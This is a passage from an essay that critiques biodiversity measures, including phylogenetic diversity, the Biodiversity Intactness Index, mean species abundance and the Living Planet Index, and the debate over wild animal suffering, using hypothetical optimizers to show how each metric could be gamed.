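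This is the best evidence that PD benefits people, and it holds on separate continents as well as worldwide. But only a third of the genera had any recorded use, and the most common use was ornamental. People also tend to use whatever plants grow nearby, so some of the spread across the tree may reflect where cultures lived. And the argument for PD is mostly about undiscovered uses, and known uses are only a rough guide to those.

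Rubber plants were the one category where PD did significantly worse than chance, because they cluster in a few parts of the tree. *Conserving evolutionarily distinct species is critical to safeguard human well-being* (Molina-Venegas, 2021) mapped the uses of 9,521 species and found the reason for both the successes and the failures. Medicinal and edible plants belong to genera scattered across the tree, so a program that samples distant branches will include many of them. The ginkgo, the most isolated seed plant, has seven types of use. But most fodder comes from grasses and legumes. A program with a small budget would keep only one grass, so it would have to choose between wheat, rice and maize.

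Plant chemistry shows that a good indicator is not always a good objective. *Beyond phylogeny* compared PD with the variety of chemical compounds in the Gentianales, the order of plants that includes coffee. Groups of plants with higher PD tended to have more compounds and more dissimilar ones. But choosing species to maximize PD was unlikely to maximize chemical diversity, and the paper recommends measuring chemical diversity directly when the goal is to conserve it.

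### Why an old branch might deserve priority

Even if planners could measure evolutionary distinctness perfectly, they would still need a reason to rank species by it. IAI's *First into the ark* argues that without an account of what people value in species, planners might as well rank them by size or colorfulness.

Defenders of phylogenetic diversity (PD) give several reasons to value a species with few close relatives. It adds more variety than a species with many, may have unusual features that turn out to be useful, and might help ecosystems recover from future shocks. It is also valuable as a relic of a very long history, and many people find such species wonderful.

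None of these arguments is strong alone. The argument from variety assumes that evolutionary variety matters more than other kinds, which is the point in dispute. Resilience is a particularly weak reason over the next century or so, since an ecosystem is unlikely to depend on a rare reptile found on a few islands. History and wonder are good reasons for many people, but a common species can also have a long history with humans, and an ordinary songbird can be lovely. Together the arguments probably justify EDGE, because it helps to correct conservationists' long neglect of evolutionary history. They don't justify sacrificing any number of beetles to save one tuatara, which an optimizer maximizing PD might do.

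### Manufactured species

Santana had used the prospect of engineered species as an objection to valuing diversity for its own sake. Gyngell (2017), in *Synthetic life and biodiversity*, describing work with the philosopher Julian Savulescu, accepts that prospect. They take no position on whether biodiversity is valuable, but argue that if it is, people have reason to create new species as well as to save existing ones. Gyngell answers three objections:

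- Perhaps the present amount of biodiversity is ideal. That would be a remarkable coincidence after centuries of extinction, and it would mean that the world had too much when humans first appeared.
- Perhaps nature is so finely balanced that additions will damage it. Gyngell replies that ecosystems are rarely stable to begin with, and that new arrivals usually have weak effects, at least away from islands.
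- Perhaps existing species have a right to continue, while species that don't exist have no right to begin. But few people think a species is the kind of thing that can have rights.

The first reply is convincing. The second is less convincing, because many island species are found nowhere else, and introduced animals have done some of their worst damage on islands. Gyngell also concedes, in answer to readers, that natural species may have a value that synthetic ones lack. Sandler defends the more modest claim that inventing species is sometimes permissible. People who accept that claim can still choose not to invent any, but an optimizer rewarded for each new species will make them whenever doing so takes few resources.

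One of Gyngell's readers imagined people wiping out half of all vertebrate species and creating an equal number of very different ones. Richness would be unchanged. FD might well rise, since the designers could pick unusual traits. PD would fall if the branches measure time, because a species made last year adds only one year to the tree, while losing the tuatara would remove about 250 million. The fall might be small, since surviving relatives would keep many of the shared branches. This is a strength of PD, but it depends on the unit. If the branches measured genetic changes, a laboratory could add as much length as it liked by filling a genome with meaningless edits.

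### The highest-scoring worlds

An optimizer with enough technology and no other goal would maximize each of these measures in a different way. For richness, it would make as many species as it could store. Microbes would need the fewest resources, and Gyngell mentions that the Venter Lab has already built a cell with a smaller genome than any other known independent organism. The optimizer could also keep insects in thousands of separate jars until they no longer interbred. It might not need a laboratory, because biologists disagree about where one species ends and another begins, and an optimizer with influence over the official list could split existing species.

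Even a program limited to natural species would fill its collection with species that few people had in mind. Maier (2012), in *Theories of Biodiversity Value*, a chapter of his book against the usual defenses of biodiversity, cites an estimate that parasites outnumber free-living species four to one. A program maximizing a Hill number of a higher order would also keep every species equally common, including the parasites.

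FD depends only on the species with the most extreme traits. Once a planner has saved the hunting beetle and the leaf-eater, the other two species in the example add nothing to the score. Measuring more traits gives the enclosing shape more corners, but any number of species inside it can still go extinct without lowering the score. If body weight is one of the traits, the score also has no upper limit. The program could keep raising it by engineering an animal heavier than a blue whale, while letting most animals with intermediate traits die out.

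An optimizer that maximizes phylogenetic diversity (PD), measured in time, would keep every lineage that exists today, but it would need only one specimen of each. With a limited budget, it would start with species that have few or no close living relatives, such as the tuatara, the ginkgo and the platypus, and it might keep a single beetle to represent several hundred thousand beetle species. Requiring a breeding population of each species would improve the target, but the optimizer could still meet it by keeping the animals in a warehouse.

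All these measures fail the tests for the good of individual organisms and the absence of suffering, because the formulas don't depend on how any animal lives. They also fail the test for working ecological wholes. FD comes closest, since a trait such as diet describes an organism's role in an ecosystem. But a caged predator scores the same as one with prey to hunt.

Richness and FD don't measure natural origin, since a manufactured species counts as much as a natural one. PD does better if it measures time, because the score then depends on lines of descent that nobody can fake. But it doesn't require the same continuity of places, so a mine could destroy Elliot's dunes without lowering PD as long as their plants survived somewhere else. PD also has the best evidence of benefits to people, but it doesn't guarantee them, since a plan could save nearly all of the plant kingdom's evolutionary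 history and still lose both rice and maize.

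## Biodiversity intactness and ecological integrity

An optimizer that maximizes species richness can raise its score by adding any species, including one bred in a laboratory. Intactness indices instead compare a place with a reference state, usually its condition before modern industry or the condition of a similar place that people have barely touched. Their designers intend a site to score 100% when its native species are as abundant as in that state, so adding new species should not raise the score. But some versions of the calculation give higher scores for abundance above the reference level, and averaging lets one species' gain offset another's loss.

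### An average over species

Robert Scholes and Reinette Biggs proposed the Biodiversity Intactness Index (BII) in 2005. For one parcel of land, the formula is

BII = Σ RᵢIᵢₖ / Σ Rᵢ

Here i is a group of species that respond to people in similar ways, such as forest birds, and Rᵢ is the number of native species in the group that should live there. Iᵢₖ is the group's abundance under land use k as a share of its reference abundance. A country's score is the average over its parcels.

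Few places have enough field counts to fill in the formula, so Scholes and Biggs relied on expert estimates. Clements, Biggs and colleagues (2025), in *A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa*, did the same on a larger scale with 200 experts, including researchers, park rangers and field guides. Their reference state is around the year 1700. Almost no wildlife records survive from that time, so the experts used remote protected areas instead. The region scored 76%, with averages of 95% for strictly protected land, 48% for cropland and 29% for timber plantations.

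Every species counts equally, so the groups with the most species dominate the score. The African data cover about 45,000 plant species and 5,400 land vertebrate species, of which 102 are large mammals. Large plant-eaters have fallen to between 20% and 52% of their reference abundance, but this barely affects the total. In a parcel with 1,000 native species, ten of them large mammals, losing all ten would lower the score by at most one percentage point if none had been above its reference level. Elephants alone probably matter more than that to a savanna, since they keep it open by knocking down trees.

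### From field surveys to a map

Most BII figures now come from PREDICTS, a project led by the Natural History Museum in London, which uses field surveys in place of expert estimates. PREDICTS's *BII tutorial* explains the calculation, which goes like this:

1. Collect surveys that sampled several sites with different land uses in the same way, such as beetle traps in a forest and in nearby fields.
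2. Fit a statistical model of how the total number of organisms at a site depends on land use.
3. Fit another model of how closely a site's mix of species resembles the mix in minimally used primary vegetation, meaning natural vegetation that people have never cleared and hardly use.
4. Divide each model's predictions by its prediction for minimally used primary vegetation.
5. Apply both results to a map of land use and multiply them, cell by cell.

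The database now holds surveys of more than 50,000 sites and 75,000 species, according to Purvis, De Palma and colleagues (2026), in *The Biodiversity Intactness Index*. For teaching, the tutorial fits a simplified model to data from the Americas. Its coefficients imply these scores for land with a single use:

| Land use | Abundance | Similarity | BII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally used primary vegetation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
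| Regrown (secondary) vegetation | 111% | 97% | 108% |
| Plantation forest | 86% | 89% | 77% |
| Cropland | 93% | 56% | 53% |
| City | 79% | 53% | 42% |
| Pasture | 95% | 36% | 34% |

Cropland holds nearly as many organisms as primary vegetation, but its mix of species is very different, so the calculation needs both models. A program set to maximize this score would clear primary forest and let it grow back, because regrowth scores 108%. It would also build cities on pasture. But the full PREDICTS models separate regrowth by age where possible, and many include the density of people and roads.

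Even the full models score land by its type, regardless of which animals live there. If hunters empty a remote forest of animals without building a road, its score stays the same. The score also doesn't change if a farmer brings skylarks back to a wheat field. The models assume that wildlife has already adjusted to the current land use, although this can take centuries. In *Annual changes in the Biodiversity Intactness Index*, De Palma, Hoskins and colleagues (2021) found that the index rose most in the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, apparently because people had abandoned farmland there. They called this result overly optimistic. An optimizer could therefore be rewarded for a recovered forest soon after farming stopped, before the wildlife had recovered.

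### High scores in cleared landscapes

On the first global PREDICTS map, published in 2016, the average BII of the world's land was 84.6% for 2005. Martin, Green and Balmford, in *Is biodiversity as intact as we think it is?*, noted that BII exceeded 90% in eastern Madagascar and much of Southeast Asia, where people have cleared a great deal of forest. On a finer map of the UK, the centers of large cities scored more than 50%, and big plantations of non-native conifers had the highest scores, above 95%.

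Martin and colleagues compared the global map with an estimate of how much plant matter remains on the land relative to a world without human activity, and expected the two to rise and fall together. Across 32 biodiversity hotspots, which are regions with many unique species and little original vegetation left, the correlation was −0.6, so the hotspots that had lost more plant matter tended to score as more intact on the map. They wrote that they did not understand why.

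They also found it hard to see how BII could be higher than the share of plant matter remaining. It could be, because felling a forest removes most of its plant matter at once, while many of its smaller species may survive in the scrub that follows. The negative correlation is much harder to explain. The African experts later found similar errors for whole countries. They scored Rwanda at 48% and Nigeria at 53%, the lowest in the region, while the 2016 map had put both above 90%.

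The PREDICTS team now accepts that its 2016 estimate understated losses. For the UK, Purvis, in *Global biodiversity indicators from heterogeneous re purposed data*, listed several possible reasons:

- The land-use map had no category for plantations.
- Island wildlife may be more sensitive to people.
- Farmers cleared much of the country long ago, so little natural vegetation remains from which species could return.
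- The models ignored the breaking up of habitat into small pieces.

The team has since revised its method substantially. *Global maps of Biodiversity Intactness Index* (Sanchez-Ortiz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) modelled islands separately from mainlands. De Palma and colleagues restricted the baseline, which had included heavily used primary vegetation, to minimally used vegetation. More recently, PREDICTS adopted a stricter measure of similarity. If a forest has 35 birds of one species and 15 of another, and a field has 15 of the first and 35 of the second, the old measure gives a similarity of 100% because all the field's birds belong to species found in the forest. The new measure gives 60%.

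These changes in method have a large effect on the results. De Palma and colleagues estimated a BII of 61.7% for tropical and subtropical forest regions in 2012, whereas the 2016 map had given 92% for 2005. Their new model estimated that BII fell by 1.9 points between 2001 and 2012. The change of method therefore moved the score about sixteen times as far as eleven years of damage did, and a government could raise its score more by choosing the version of the model than by protecting forest.

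The Natural History Museum estimated that global biodiversity intactness averaged 75% in 2020, or below 69% if more productive land is given more weight. The newest maps come from the companies Impact Observatory and Vizzuality. Vizzuality (2026) reports that about 4 million square kilometers of land, an area larger than India, fell from above 90% intactness to below it between 2017 and 2025. But the companies' *Biodiversity Intactness 100m v1.1* keeps the model coefficients of an earlier release based on the 2016 method, so it may lack some of PREDICTS's later corrections.

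The 90% limit comes from the planetary boundaries framework, which proposes limits on how far people can safely alter the Earth. Its designers thought the true limit could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, and De Palma and colleagues doubt that anyone knows whether a sharp limit exists. Investors use the scores despite this uncertainty. Bloomberg combines BII maps with the locations of company assets to summarize risks for nearly 50,000 firms.

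### Species above their reference level

Mean species abundance (MSA) is the main alternative to BII. Stimpson, Bull and Milner-Gulland, in *Comparing mean species abundance and the biodiversity intactness index*, give its formula as

MSA = (1/S) Σ min(Aᵢ / Bᵢ, 1)

S is the number of species at the reference site, Bᵢ is the abundance of species i there, and Aᵢ is its abundance at the site under assessment. A species can score at most 1, and species absent from the reference site score nothing. In the expert version of BII, a native species that thrives around people can score up to 2.

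PREDICTS sets no upper limit on abundance. It aims to exclude non-native species, but surveys often don't distinguish them from native ones, so it relies on similarity to primary vegetation to filter them out. Stimpson and colleagues show that this filter fails once a site has more organisms in total than the reference site, and non-native species then raise the score.

They calculated MSA and BII for about 1,200 pairs of real sites and found that the two measures ranked the sites fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.63. At a few sites, the scores were very different. Dozens of new ground beetle species, many in large numbers, had moved into one patch of arable land, which scored 0.5 on MSA and 231 (23,100% intact) on BII. In a Brazilian savanna, nearly all the native ants had gone and MSA was 0.007, but a single abundant new species raised BII to 0.69. An optimizer maximizing BII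 would try to make more sites like the beetle site, which an ecologist would discard as an outlier.

The treatment of common species also determines whether an index registers an extinction. Take an invented valley with 40, 30, 20 and 8 birds of four widespread species, plus 2 birds of an endemic, a species found nowhere else. The endemic dies out. In one case, the most common species gains 2 birds, and in the other it doubles to 80:

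| Measure | Common species gains 2 | Common species doubles |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | 80% | 80% |
| BII, expert version | 81% | 100% |
| BII, old PREDICTS similarity | 100% | 138% |
| BII, new PREDICTS similarity | 98% | 135% |

Under the expert version, doubling the population of one common bird exactly offsets the extinction. Under either PREDICTS version, the valley scores higher than before. Stimpson and colleagues suggest limiting BII to native species and to scores between 0 and 1 if it is to measure intactness. That would remove the reward for doubling, but the endemic would still count for only 2% of the score because it made up only 2% of the birds.

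MSA does best here, but it loses this advantage when averaged over a large area. Suppose a country has 200,000 square kilometers of land, and one square kilometer has 500 native species, including one found nowhere else. The extinction of that species lowers the national MSA by one part in 100 million. Losing a common bird from the same square kilometer lowers it by the same amount, although the bird still lives everywhere else.

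### Replacing extinction with intactness

Climate researchers have already used BII in place of a goal about extinction. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium has criteria for evaluating scenarios of the coming decades, which are produced by models that combine the economy, energy and land use. For biodiversity, the consortium interprets the UN aim of halting human-caused extinctions by 2030 as "a non-negative change rate of the biodiversity intactness index".

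The substitution is understandable because these models project land use, and researchers can calculate BII from that. But a stable BII is neither necessary nor sufficient for halting extinctions. BII would fall if common species declined slightly everywhere, even if no species died out, and enough abandoned poor pasture would raise it even while endemic species disappeared.

The simplified PREDICTS model shows how easily an optimizer could satisfy the criterion. Turning a square kilometer of primary forest into cropland loses 47 points, and letting a square kilometer of pasture grow back gains 74. A program could therefore clear three square kilometers of forest full of endemic species for every two of pasture it abandoned, and BII would still rise slightly. If the forest soil were fertile, this would also be the profitable plan.

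The museum's 2021 projections of BII left out the direct effects of climate change on wildlife, and in 2026 Purvis and colleagues still listed adding them as future work. Under such projections, a very hot scenario could pass the biodiversity test as long as it used little land. The test may still help reject scenarios that convert huge areas to crops, but calling it a test for extinctions is misleading.

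### Ecological integrity

Ecological integrity is broader than intactness because it covers an ecosystem's structure and processes as well as its species. The biologist James Karr introduced the best-known index of it in 1981, for streams in the American Midwest. Biologists net the fish at a site and rate the catch on 12 measures, such as the number of native species and the share of fish with tumors or other signs of disease. They score each measure 5, 3 or 1, depending on how close it is to the value expected in a barely disturbed stream of similar size in the region, so the total ranges from 12 to 60.

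Twelve separate ratings are more informative than a single average because a manager can see which part of the stream's life is in trouble. An optimizer given only the total lacks this detail. A stream that has lost all its most sensitive fish still scores 56 out of 60 if it gets the top rating on the other eleven measures.

Researchers map forest integrity from satellite images because field sampling, such as netting fish, can't cover a whole continent. A global index published in 2020 gives forests lower scores for nearby roads, farms and felled trees, and for lost connections to other forest. It infers damage such as hunting from how close people are, so, like BII, it mostly measures human pressure. In *The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework needs headline indicators*, Giles (2024) calls for official measures that can track forest integrity.

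An average integrity score for the remaining forest also rewards clearing damaged forest. If a country has two forests of equal size that score 9 and 5, it can raise the average from 7 to 9 by clearing the damaged one. While governments were negotiating the Kunming-Montreal framework, a group of ecologists proposed a goal that would prevent this by covering each ecosystem's area, integrity and risk of collapse. A planner who had to satisfy all three parts could not succeed by destroying the worst land or by perfectly restoring a wood that was too small to last.

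*A Defense of Integrity as a Conservation Concept* (Scoville 2016) gives the fullest philosophical case for caring about integrity. A landscape is usually said to have integrity if people have changed it relatively little and it keeps most of its native plants and animals. Scoville loosens this definition by treating integrity as a matter of degree and by arguing that a newly arrived species need not reduce it if the species doesn't displace its neighbors. He takes this "good citizen" test from Callicott.

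Scoville takes one of his reasons for valuing integrity from Karr. Species that evolved in a place have already survived its droughts and floods, so people can see in intact landscapes what a working ecosystem looks like. These landscapes can also resupply the damaged land around them with species. Scoville adds that integrity is worth valuing for its own sake, because a new technology might one day replace its practical benefits.

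He answers three objections:

- Integrity treats people as intruders. Scoville replies that only some human activities damage it, and that controlled burning by Indigenous communities has often helped to maintain it.
- Integrity assumes that nature has a purpose, as the philosopher Mark Sagoff has argued. Scoville agrees that ecosystems aim at nothing, but thinks people can still identify patterns that last for centuries.
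- Nature always changes, so any reference state is arbitrary. Scoville concedes some arbitrariness, but defends the time before industry as a benchmark because industry made damage much faster and more widespread, and because some preindustrial landscapes survive to study.

The first two replies are persuasive. The third works for a person who, as Scoville recommends, uses history as a guide and gives it less weight where the climate has changed. But a program needs a number, and Scoville admits that the good-citizen test can't be made precise. He also says he knows of nobody who thinks integrity should be the only goal of public policy, so his defense doesn't support an optimizer that pursues only integrity.

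### Choosing the past

Some measures use a reference state to cap the score. Under MSA, a program gains nothing by breeding more deer once they have reached their reference level, or by creating a new species. This is an advantage over species richness, but the cap is a good target only if the past state it is based on was a good one.

A baseline of 1700 leaves out the mammoths and giant ground sloths that disappeared from North America around 11,000 years ago, perhaps largely because of human hunters. A later baseline leaves out more losses. The Natural History Museum's *Biodiversity Intactness Index* points out that measures of recent change can look stable or even improve in Europe, because most of the losses there happened long ago. The UK scored 53% in 2021, in the bottom tenth of countries. Developed countries with low but stable scores can easily promise no further decline, while many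 developing countries would find it easier to promise a minimum level.

Mistakes about the reference state can also directly cause damage. Clements and colleagues warn that global assessments often confuse Africa's natural grazing land with planted pasture. People then mark large areas of healthy savanna for "restoration" by planting trees, which can harm the wildlife and herders who live there.

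Even with an agreed baseline, the same data can support opposite conclusions. The Natural History Museum looked at the land that matters most for services such as clean water and carbon storage. Between 2000 and 2020, BII there fell by 2.12 percentage points inside protected areas and 1.91 points outside them, and the museum concluded that current conservation efforts weren't working. But BII started at about 75% inside protected areas and about 57% outside them, so protected land lost a smaller share of its 2000 value (2.8%) than unprotected land did (3.3%).

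High scores inside reserves can mislead too. Brazil's protected areas averaged 88.82% intactness in 2020, and the Natural History Museum thinks this is probably because most of them lie in hard-to-reach parts of the Amazon. A ministry judged on the average intactness of its reserves would score well by protecting land that nobody wants to use.

The ceiling becomes a problem when a warming climate forces species to move. Suppose a butterfly moves 100 kilometers north to stay within the temperatures it can tolerate. Its old home loses MSA, and its new home gains none because the butterfly wasn't there in the reference state. A program maximizing MSA would score higher by keeping the butterfly where it was, perhaps by shading and watering its meadow indefinitely, than by helping it move. Updating the reference state would solve this, but anyone allowed to update it could also remove species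 just because they were expensive to save.

The ceiling does little to protect people, because most inhabited land is well below it. If strict protection could raise any African land to the average for protected areas, a square kilometer of timber plantation would gain 66 points, a town 61, a farm 47 and unprotected natural land 16. A program without other goals would start by emptying plantations and towns. Clements and colleagues conclude almost the opposite from the same data. They find that 84% of the region's remaining intactness is on unprotected, largely natural land, and that such working lands support more than 500 million people, so they want policies that let people and wildlife share this land.

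### Applying the five tests

Intactness comes closer than any count of variety to requiring working ecosystems. To score 100% on MSA across a whole country, a program would need fungi, insects, plants and predators at their natural abundance on every square kilometer, which would be very hard to achieve without working ecosystems. High scores short of 100% give much less assurance, since a savanna can lose all its elephants and still score 99%.

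The indices do worse on the tests for individual organisms and for suffering. Abundance doesn't measure how well animals live, though Karr's index does lower a stream's score for diseased fish. A perfect score would also require native parasites at their full natural numbers.

BII and MSA fail the test of natural origin because Elliot's copied dunes would score the same as the originals. Scoville's concept does better because it includes how far people have changed a place, but a survey of species can't measure that. Intact land supplies many benefits to people, but a place can score well on any of these indices with no one there to benefit, and the abandoned planet of wolves and deer would score 100%.

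## Wildlife abundance and the suffering of wild animals

Mean species abundance stops rising once every native species is back at its reference level. The Living Planet Index (LPI) has no such ceiling, so it keeps rising as long as wild populations grow. Most conservationists would welcome that growth, and some think abundant wildlife is good in itself. Some philosophers who care about animals disagree, because in many species nearly all the young die soon after birth, so more animals can mean more suffering.

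### An average of ratios

The Zoological Society of London (ZSL) compiles the LPI with WWF. ZSL's *Living Planet Index* bases the latest figure, the 73% decline by 2022, on 35,803 populations of 5,790 species. For each population, researchers divide the number of animals in one year by the number in the year before. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios, which for n populations is the nth root of their product, and multiply the previous year's index by it:

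I(t) = I(t − 1) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

The index starts at 1 in 1970 and is now 0.27. ZSL calculates it by averaging in stages, from populations to species to larger groups and regions, and gives more weight to groups and regions with more species.

Only proportional changes in populations affect the Living Planet Index. With equal weights, growth from 10 frogs to 20 raises the index as much as growth from one million herring to two million, and a tenfold rise in one population cancels a tenfold fall in another. Puurtinen, Elo and Kotiaho (2022), in *The Living Planet Index does not measure abundance*, imagine two populations of 100 animals. If one grows to 1,000 and the other shrinks to 10, the index doesn't change, although the total rises from 200 to 1,010. If the first grows only to 190, the total stays at 200 but the index falls by 56%.

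Real populations can produce the opposite error. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) compares black rhinos in Tanzania, which fell from 3,795 to 160 between 1980 and 2017, with those in Botswana, which rose from 30 to 50. The two countries together lost 95% of their rhinos, but the geometric mean fell 74%.

A 73% decline in the index therefore doesn't mean that the world has lost 73% of its wild animals or that 73% of populations are shrinking. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, reports that 50% of populations declined, 43% grew and 7% were stable.

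There are still good reasons to use a geometric mean. In a simple head count, changes in herring numbers would hide changes in rhino numbers, and the total would stay the same if one species doubled while another with the same population died out. In *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*, McRae, Cornford and colleagues (2025), some of whom compile the index, also value it as an early warning, since populations shrink before species go extinct.

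### How large the decline is

A geometric mean is very sensitive to steep falls. If nine populations hold steady and a tenth loses 99% of its animals, the mean drops by 37%. In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (2020), Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues removed the 354 fastest-declining populations from a set of 14,700, which turned a fall of more than 50% into slight growth. This test was one-sided, since removing the worst cases improves any average. They also built a statistical model to separate extreme populations from typical ones, and found no overall trend among the typical 98.6%. In *Do not downplay biodiversity loss* (2022), Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues replied that the same method would fail to detect global warming.

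ZSL now tests the index by removing extreme populations at both ends. In the 2026 edition, leaving out the most extreme 10% of populations changed the decline from 73% to 64%. Leaving out populations that researchers had followed for less than ten years made a much bigger difference, reducing the decline to 40%.

Critics have proposed several reasons why the calculation might exaggerate losses. Buschke, Hagan and colleagues, in *Random population fluctuations bias the Living Planet Index*, showed in simulations that random fluctuations make the index fall even when populations are stable overall. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, reply that the index correctly fell in these simulations because the populations drifted apart until many were close to extinction. They also defend the geometric mean against Puurtinen,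 because populations grow and shrink by multiplication.

Their own complaint is about sparse records. Suppose a population always has three animals, but one pair of surveys finds three and then five, and another finds three and then one. The errors are equal and opposite, but the geometric mean of 5/3 and 1/3 is about 0.75, so the index falls by a quarter. Counts of zero are also a problem, because you can't calculate a ratio from them, so ZSL adds 1% of a population's average size to every count in a series that contains a zero. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros from an earlier edition's data, the index ended at 52% of its 1970 level instead of 33%.

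The compilers, McRae, Marconi and colleagues, replied in *Maximising time-series inclusion reduces geographic and taxonomic biases* that a zero may record a real local extinction, so ignoring zeros could hide the worst losses. The critics had also switched off a rule that limits any population's change in one year to a factor of ten, which made their corrections look larger. Their full method would discard 79% of the land populations from the American tropics, but only 18% of those from Europe and northern Asia.

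The critics have found a real bias, but their remedy would discard much of the evidence from the places where losses may be worst. The decline still appears in both of ZSL's 2026 tests, though its size is very uncertain. Other ecologists would abandon the index. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026), in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, call it inappropriate and misleading and expect it to harm conservation in practice.

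### Cheap ways to raise the index

England has a legal target to halt the decline in species abundance and then raise abundance by 10%, and the government will judge its success by an index much like the LPI. McRae and colleagues observe that large recoveries in a few species or small recoveries in many could both meet such a target. In an index of 100 equally weighted species, all 100 could become 10% more abundant, or ten could become 2.6 times as abundant while the other 90 stayed the same. An agency short of money would look for the ten species that are easiest to multiply, which would often be species that lay many eggs, such as frogs.

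An optimizer could also exploit ZSL's limit on yearly changes. Suppose a fish population crashes from 10,000 to 10 in one year and then grows tenfold a year until it is back at 10,000. Under the limit, the thousandfold crash lowers the score only tenfold, but the recovery raises it a thousandfold because each year's growth is within the limit. The score ends up a hundred times higher, although the population is the same size as before. ZSL smooths longer records and excludes populations with too much influence, so its staff would probably catch a single case, but an optimizer could do this with thousands of populations, each too small to attract attention.

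### Abundance for its own sake

Conservation law usually requires much less than abundance. The Convention on Biological Diversity calls for "viable" populations, meaning ones large enough to persist. Mathews (2016), in *From Biodiversity-based Conservation to an Ethic of Bio-proportionality*, objects that this standard treats every animal beyond a viable population as surplus. She cites a review that put the average minimum viable population at 4,169 individuals, and thinks it is a double standard to accept populations of thousands for other species and billions for humans.

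Her example is the Kimberley, a region of northwestern Australia almost twice the size of the United Kingdom with about 35,000 people. Campaigners against mining there had to base their case on a handful of threatened animals, such as a small rock-wallaby, but they really wanted to save a place where wildlife still lives in vast flocks and herds. A mining company could destroy most of that abundance and still leave a viable population of every species.

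Mathews instead proposes bio-proportionality, under which each species should be as abundant as it can be while all the others are also abundant, relative to their place in the ecosystem. Even when both are abundant, eagles will always be far fewer than rabbits, because each eagle needs many prey animals. She would estimate the right proportions mainly from the mix of species that existed before major human disturbance, with room for natural change. She also rejects engineering populations beyond what they might have reached before industrialization, so her ideal sets an upper limit on populations, which the LPI does not.

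Her practical argument is that small populations often decline even when they meet official estimates of viability, because only large numbers protect a species against unpredictable disasters. This is a strong reason to aim higher than viability. Her moral argument is that wild animals have purposes of their own and don't belong to people, so they are entitled to exist and to keep their territories, much as a sovereign people is.

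This moral argument has a gap. An entitlement to exist can protect the animals alive now, but restoring a lost herd means creating animals that don't yet exist and so have no such entitlement. Mathews could answer that people owe the land to a species across generations, as they might owe land to the descendants of a displaced nation. That would justify giving the land back, but it wouldn't show that the animals born there will have good lives.

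Bio-proportionality also applies to people. Mathews thinks it requires a dramatic fall in the human population, though she insists this must be voluntary. An optimizer scored only on the proportions between species would not be penalized for reducing the population without people's consent.

### The argument from early death

The case against abundance starts from how animals reproduce:

1. Many wild animals can suffer.
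2. If a population is to stay the same size, each pair can leave only two offspring, on average, that live to breed.
3. In many species each pair produces hundreds or thousands of young, so nearly all of them die before breeding.
4. Many of these young die painfully, from hunger, cold, disease or predators, after lives too short to contain much enjoyment.
5. So in these species suffering probably outweighs enjoyment.
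6. So enlarging their populations probably adds more suffering than enjoyment, which is a reason not to do it.

If each pair of fish in a steady population lays 10,000 eggs in a lifetime, two of the offspring replace their parents and the other 9,998 die early. If the population doubles and then holds steady, the LPI reflects the doubling but not the additional early deaths, which number 9,998 per generation for every original pair.

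The survival figures are simple arithmetic, but how much suffering they involve depends on which of the young can feel and for how long they suffer. Suppose each survivor lives two years as an adult, so that the pair's offspring have four years of adult life between them. The early deaths could then involve these amounts of suffering:

| Young that die after they can feel | Each suffers for | Total suffering |
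|---|---|---|
| 9,998 | one minute | 7 days |
| 9,998 | one day | 27 years |
| 98 | one minute | 1.6 hours |
| 98 | one day | 98 days |

If adult life is pleasant, and a minute of dying is as bad as a minute of adult life is good, then suffering outweighs enjoyment only in the second row. For suffering to outweigh enjoyment in the first row, dying would have to be about 210 times as intense as ordinary adult pleasure. It might be, if the fish is being eaten alive, but nobody knows how to measure this. The conclusion also changes if preventing misery matters more than creating happiness.

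Oscar Horta defends the pessimistic view in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010) with the example of cod, which can lay millions of eggs. He argues that so many young fish die that their total suffering is vast, even if each has only a small chance of being conscious and dies quickly. He thinks people should help wild animals where they can. His numbers are a good reason to take the subject seriously, but a vast amount of suffering doesn't by itself show that suffering outweighs enjoyment.

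Heather Browning and Walter Veit reply in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) that wild lives may often be much better than pessimists assume. Many animals may die quickly or before they can feel anything, and those that survive may enjoy eating, exploring and each other's company. Browning and Veit don't claim to have proved that wild lives are good overall, and they think both sides are relying on intuition until scientists can measure welfare in the wild. This seems right, and it is a more serious problem for the pessimists' fifth step than for their fourth, because painful deaths are easier to observe than the balance of good and bad experiences over whole lives.

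The ecologist Luke Hecht has suggested a measure called "welfare expectancy" (2021), which combines an animal's chance of reaching each age with its average welfare at that age, so that the brief lives of the young count alongside those of adults. Ecologists have survival data for many species but very little data on welfare.

### Whether evolution favors suffering

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), which proposed a science of animal welfare in the wild, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to determine from theory whether wild animals' suffering exceeds their enjoyment. Feelings motivate animals, since success brings enjoyment and failure brings suffering. Producing feelings takes energy, so natural selection should favor animals that get enough motivation using the least energy. Ng concluded that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment because failure is much more common than success.

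In a simplified version of the idea, the result depends heavily on how quickly the resources a feeling uses increase with its intensity. The fish above has 4,999 failures for every success. Suppose motivation depends on the gap in feeling between success and failure, and natural selection minimizes the average resources used to produce that gap. Because failure is so common, the most efficient arrangement pairs mild suffering with intense enjoyment. If the resources used rise with the square of a feeling's intensity, total suffering and total enjoyment are equal. If they rise with the cube, total suffering is about 71 times total enjoyment. If they rise with the power of 1.5, total enjoyment is 4,999 times total suffering.

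*Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?* (2019), by Zach Groff and Ng, corrects an error in Ng's original mathematics. The corrected model doesn't show whether suffering or enjoyment predominates, and a higher rate of failure can make average welfare either better or worse. The correction doesn't refute Horta's argument, which is based on the number of early deaths, but it does remove the argument's best theoretical support.

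### Abundance, biomass and welfare as objectives

Imagine a fenced reserve with enough food for 60,000 voles, for 200 deer, or for any mixture in between. A deer eats as much as 300 voles but weighs as much as 2,000. A program that controls the numbers of both would choose these populations:

| Objective | Voles | Deer |
|---|---|---|
| Most animals | 60,000 | 0 |
| Most biomass (total weight) | 0 | 200 |
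| Highest geometric mean, as in the LPI | 30,000 | 100 |
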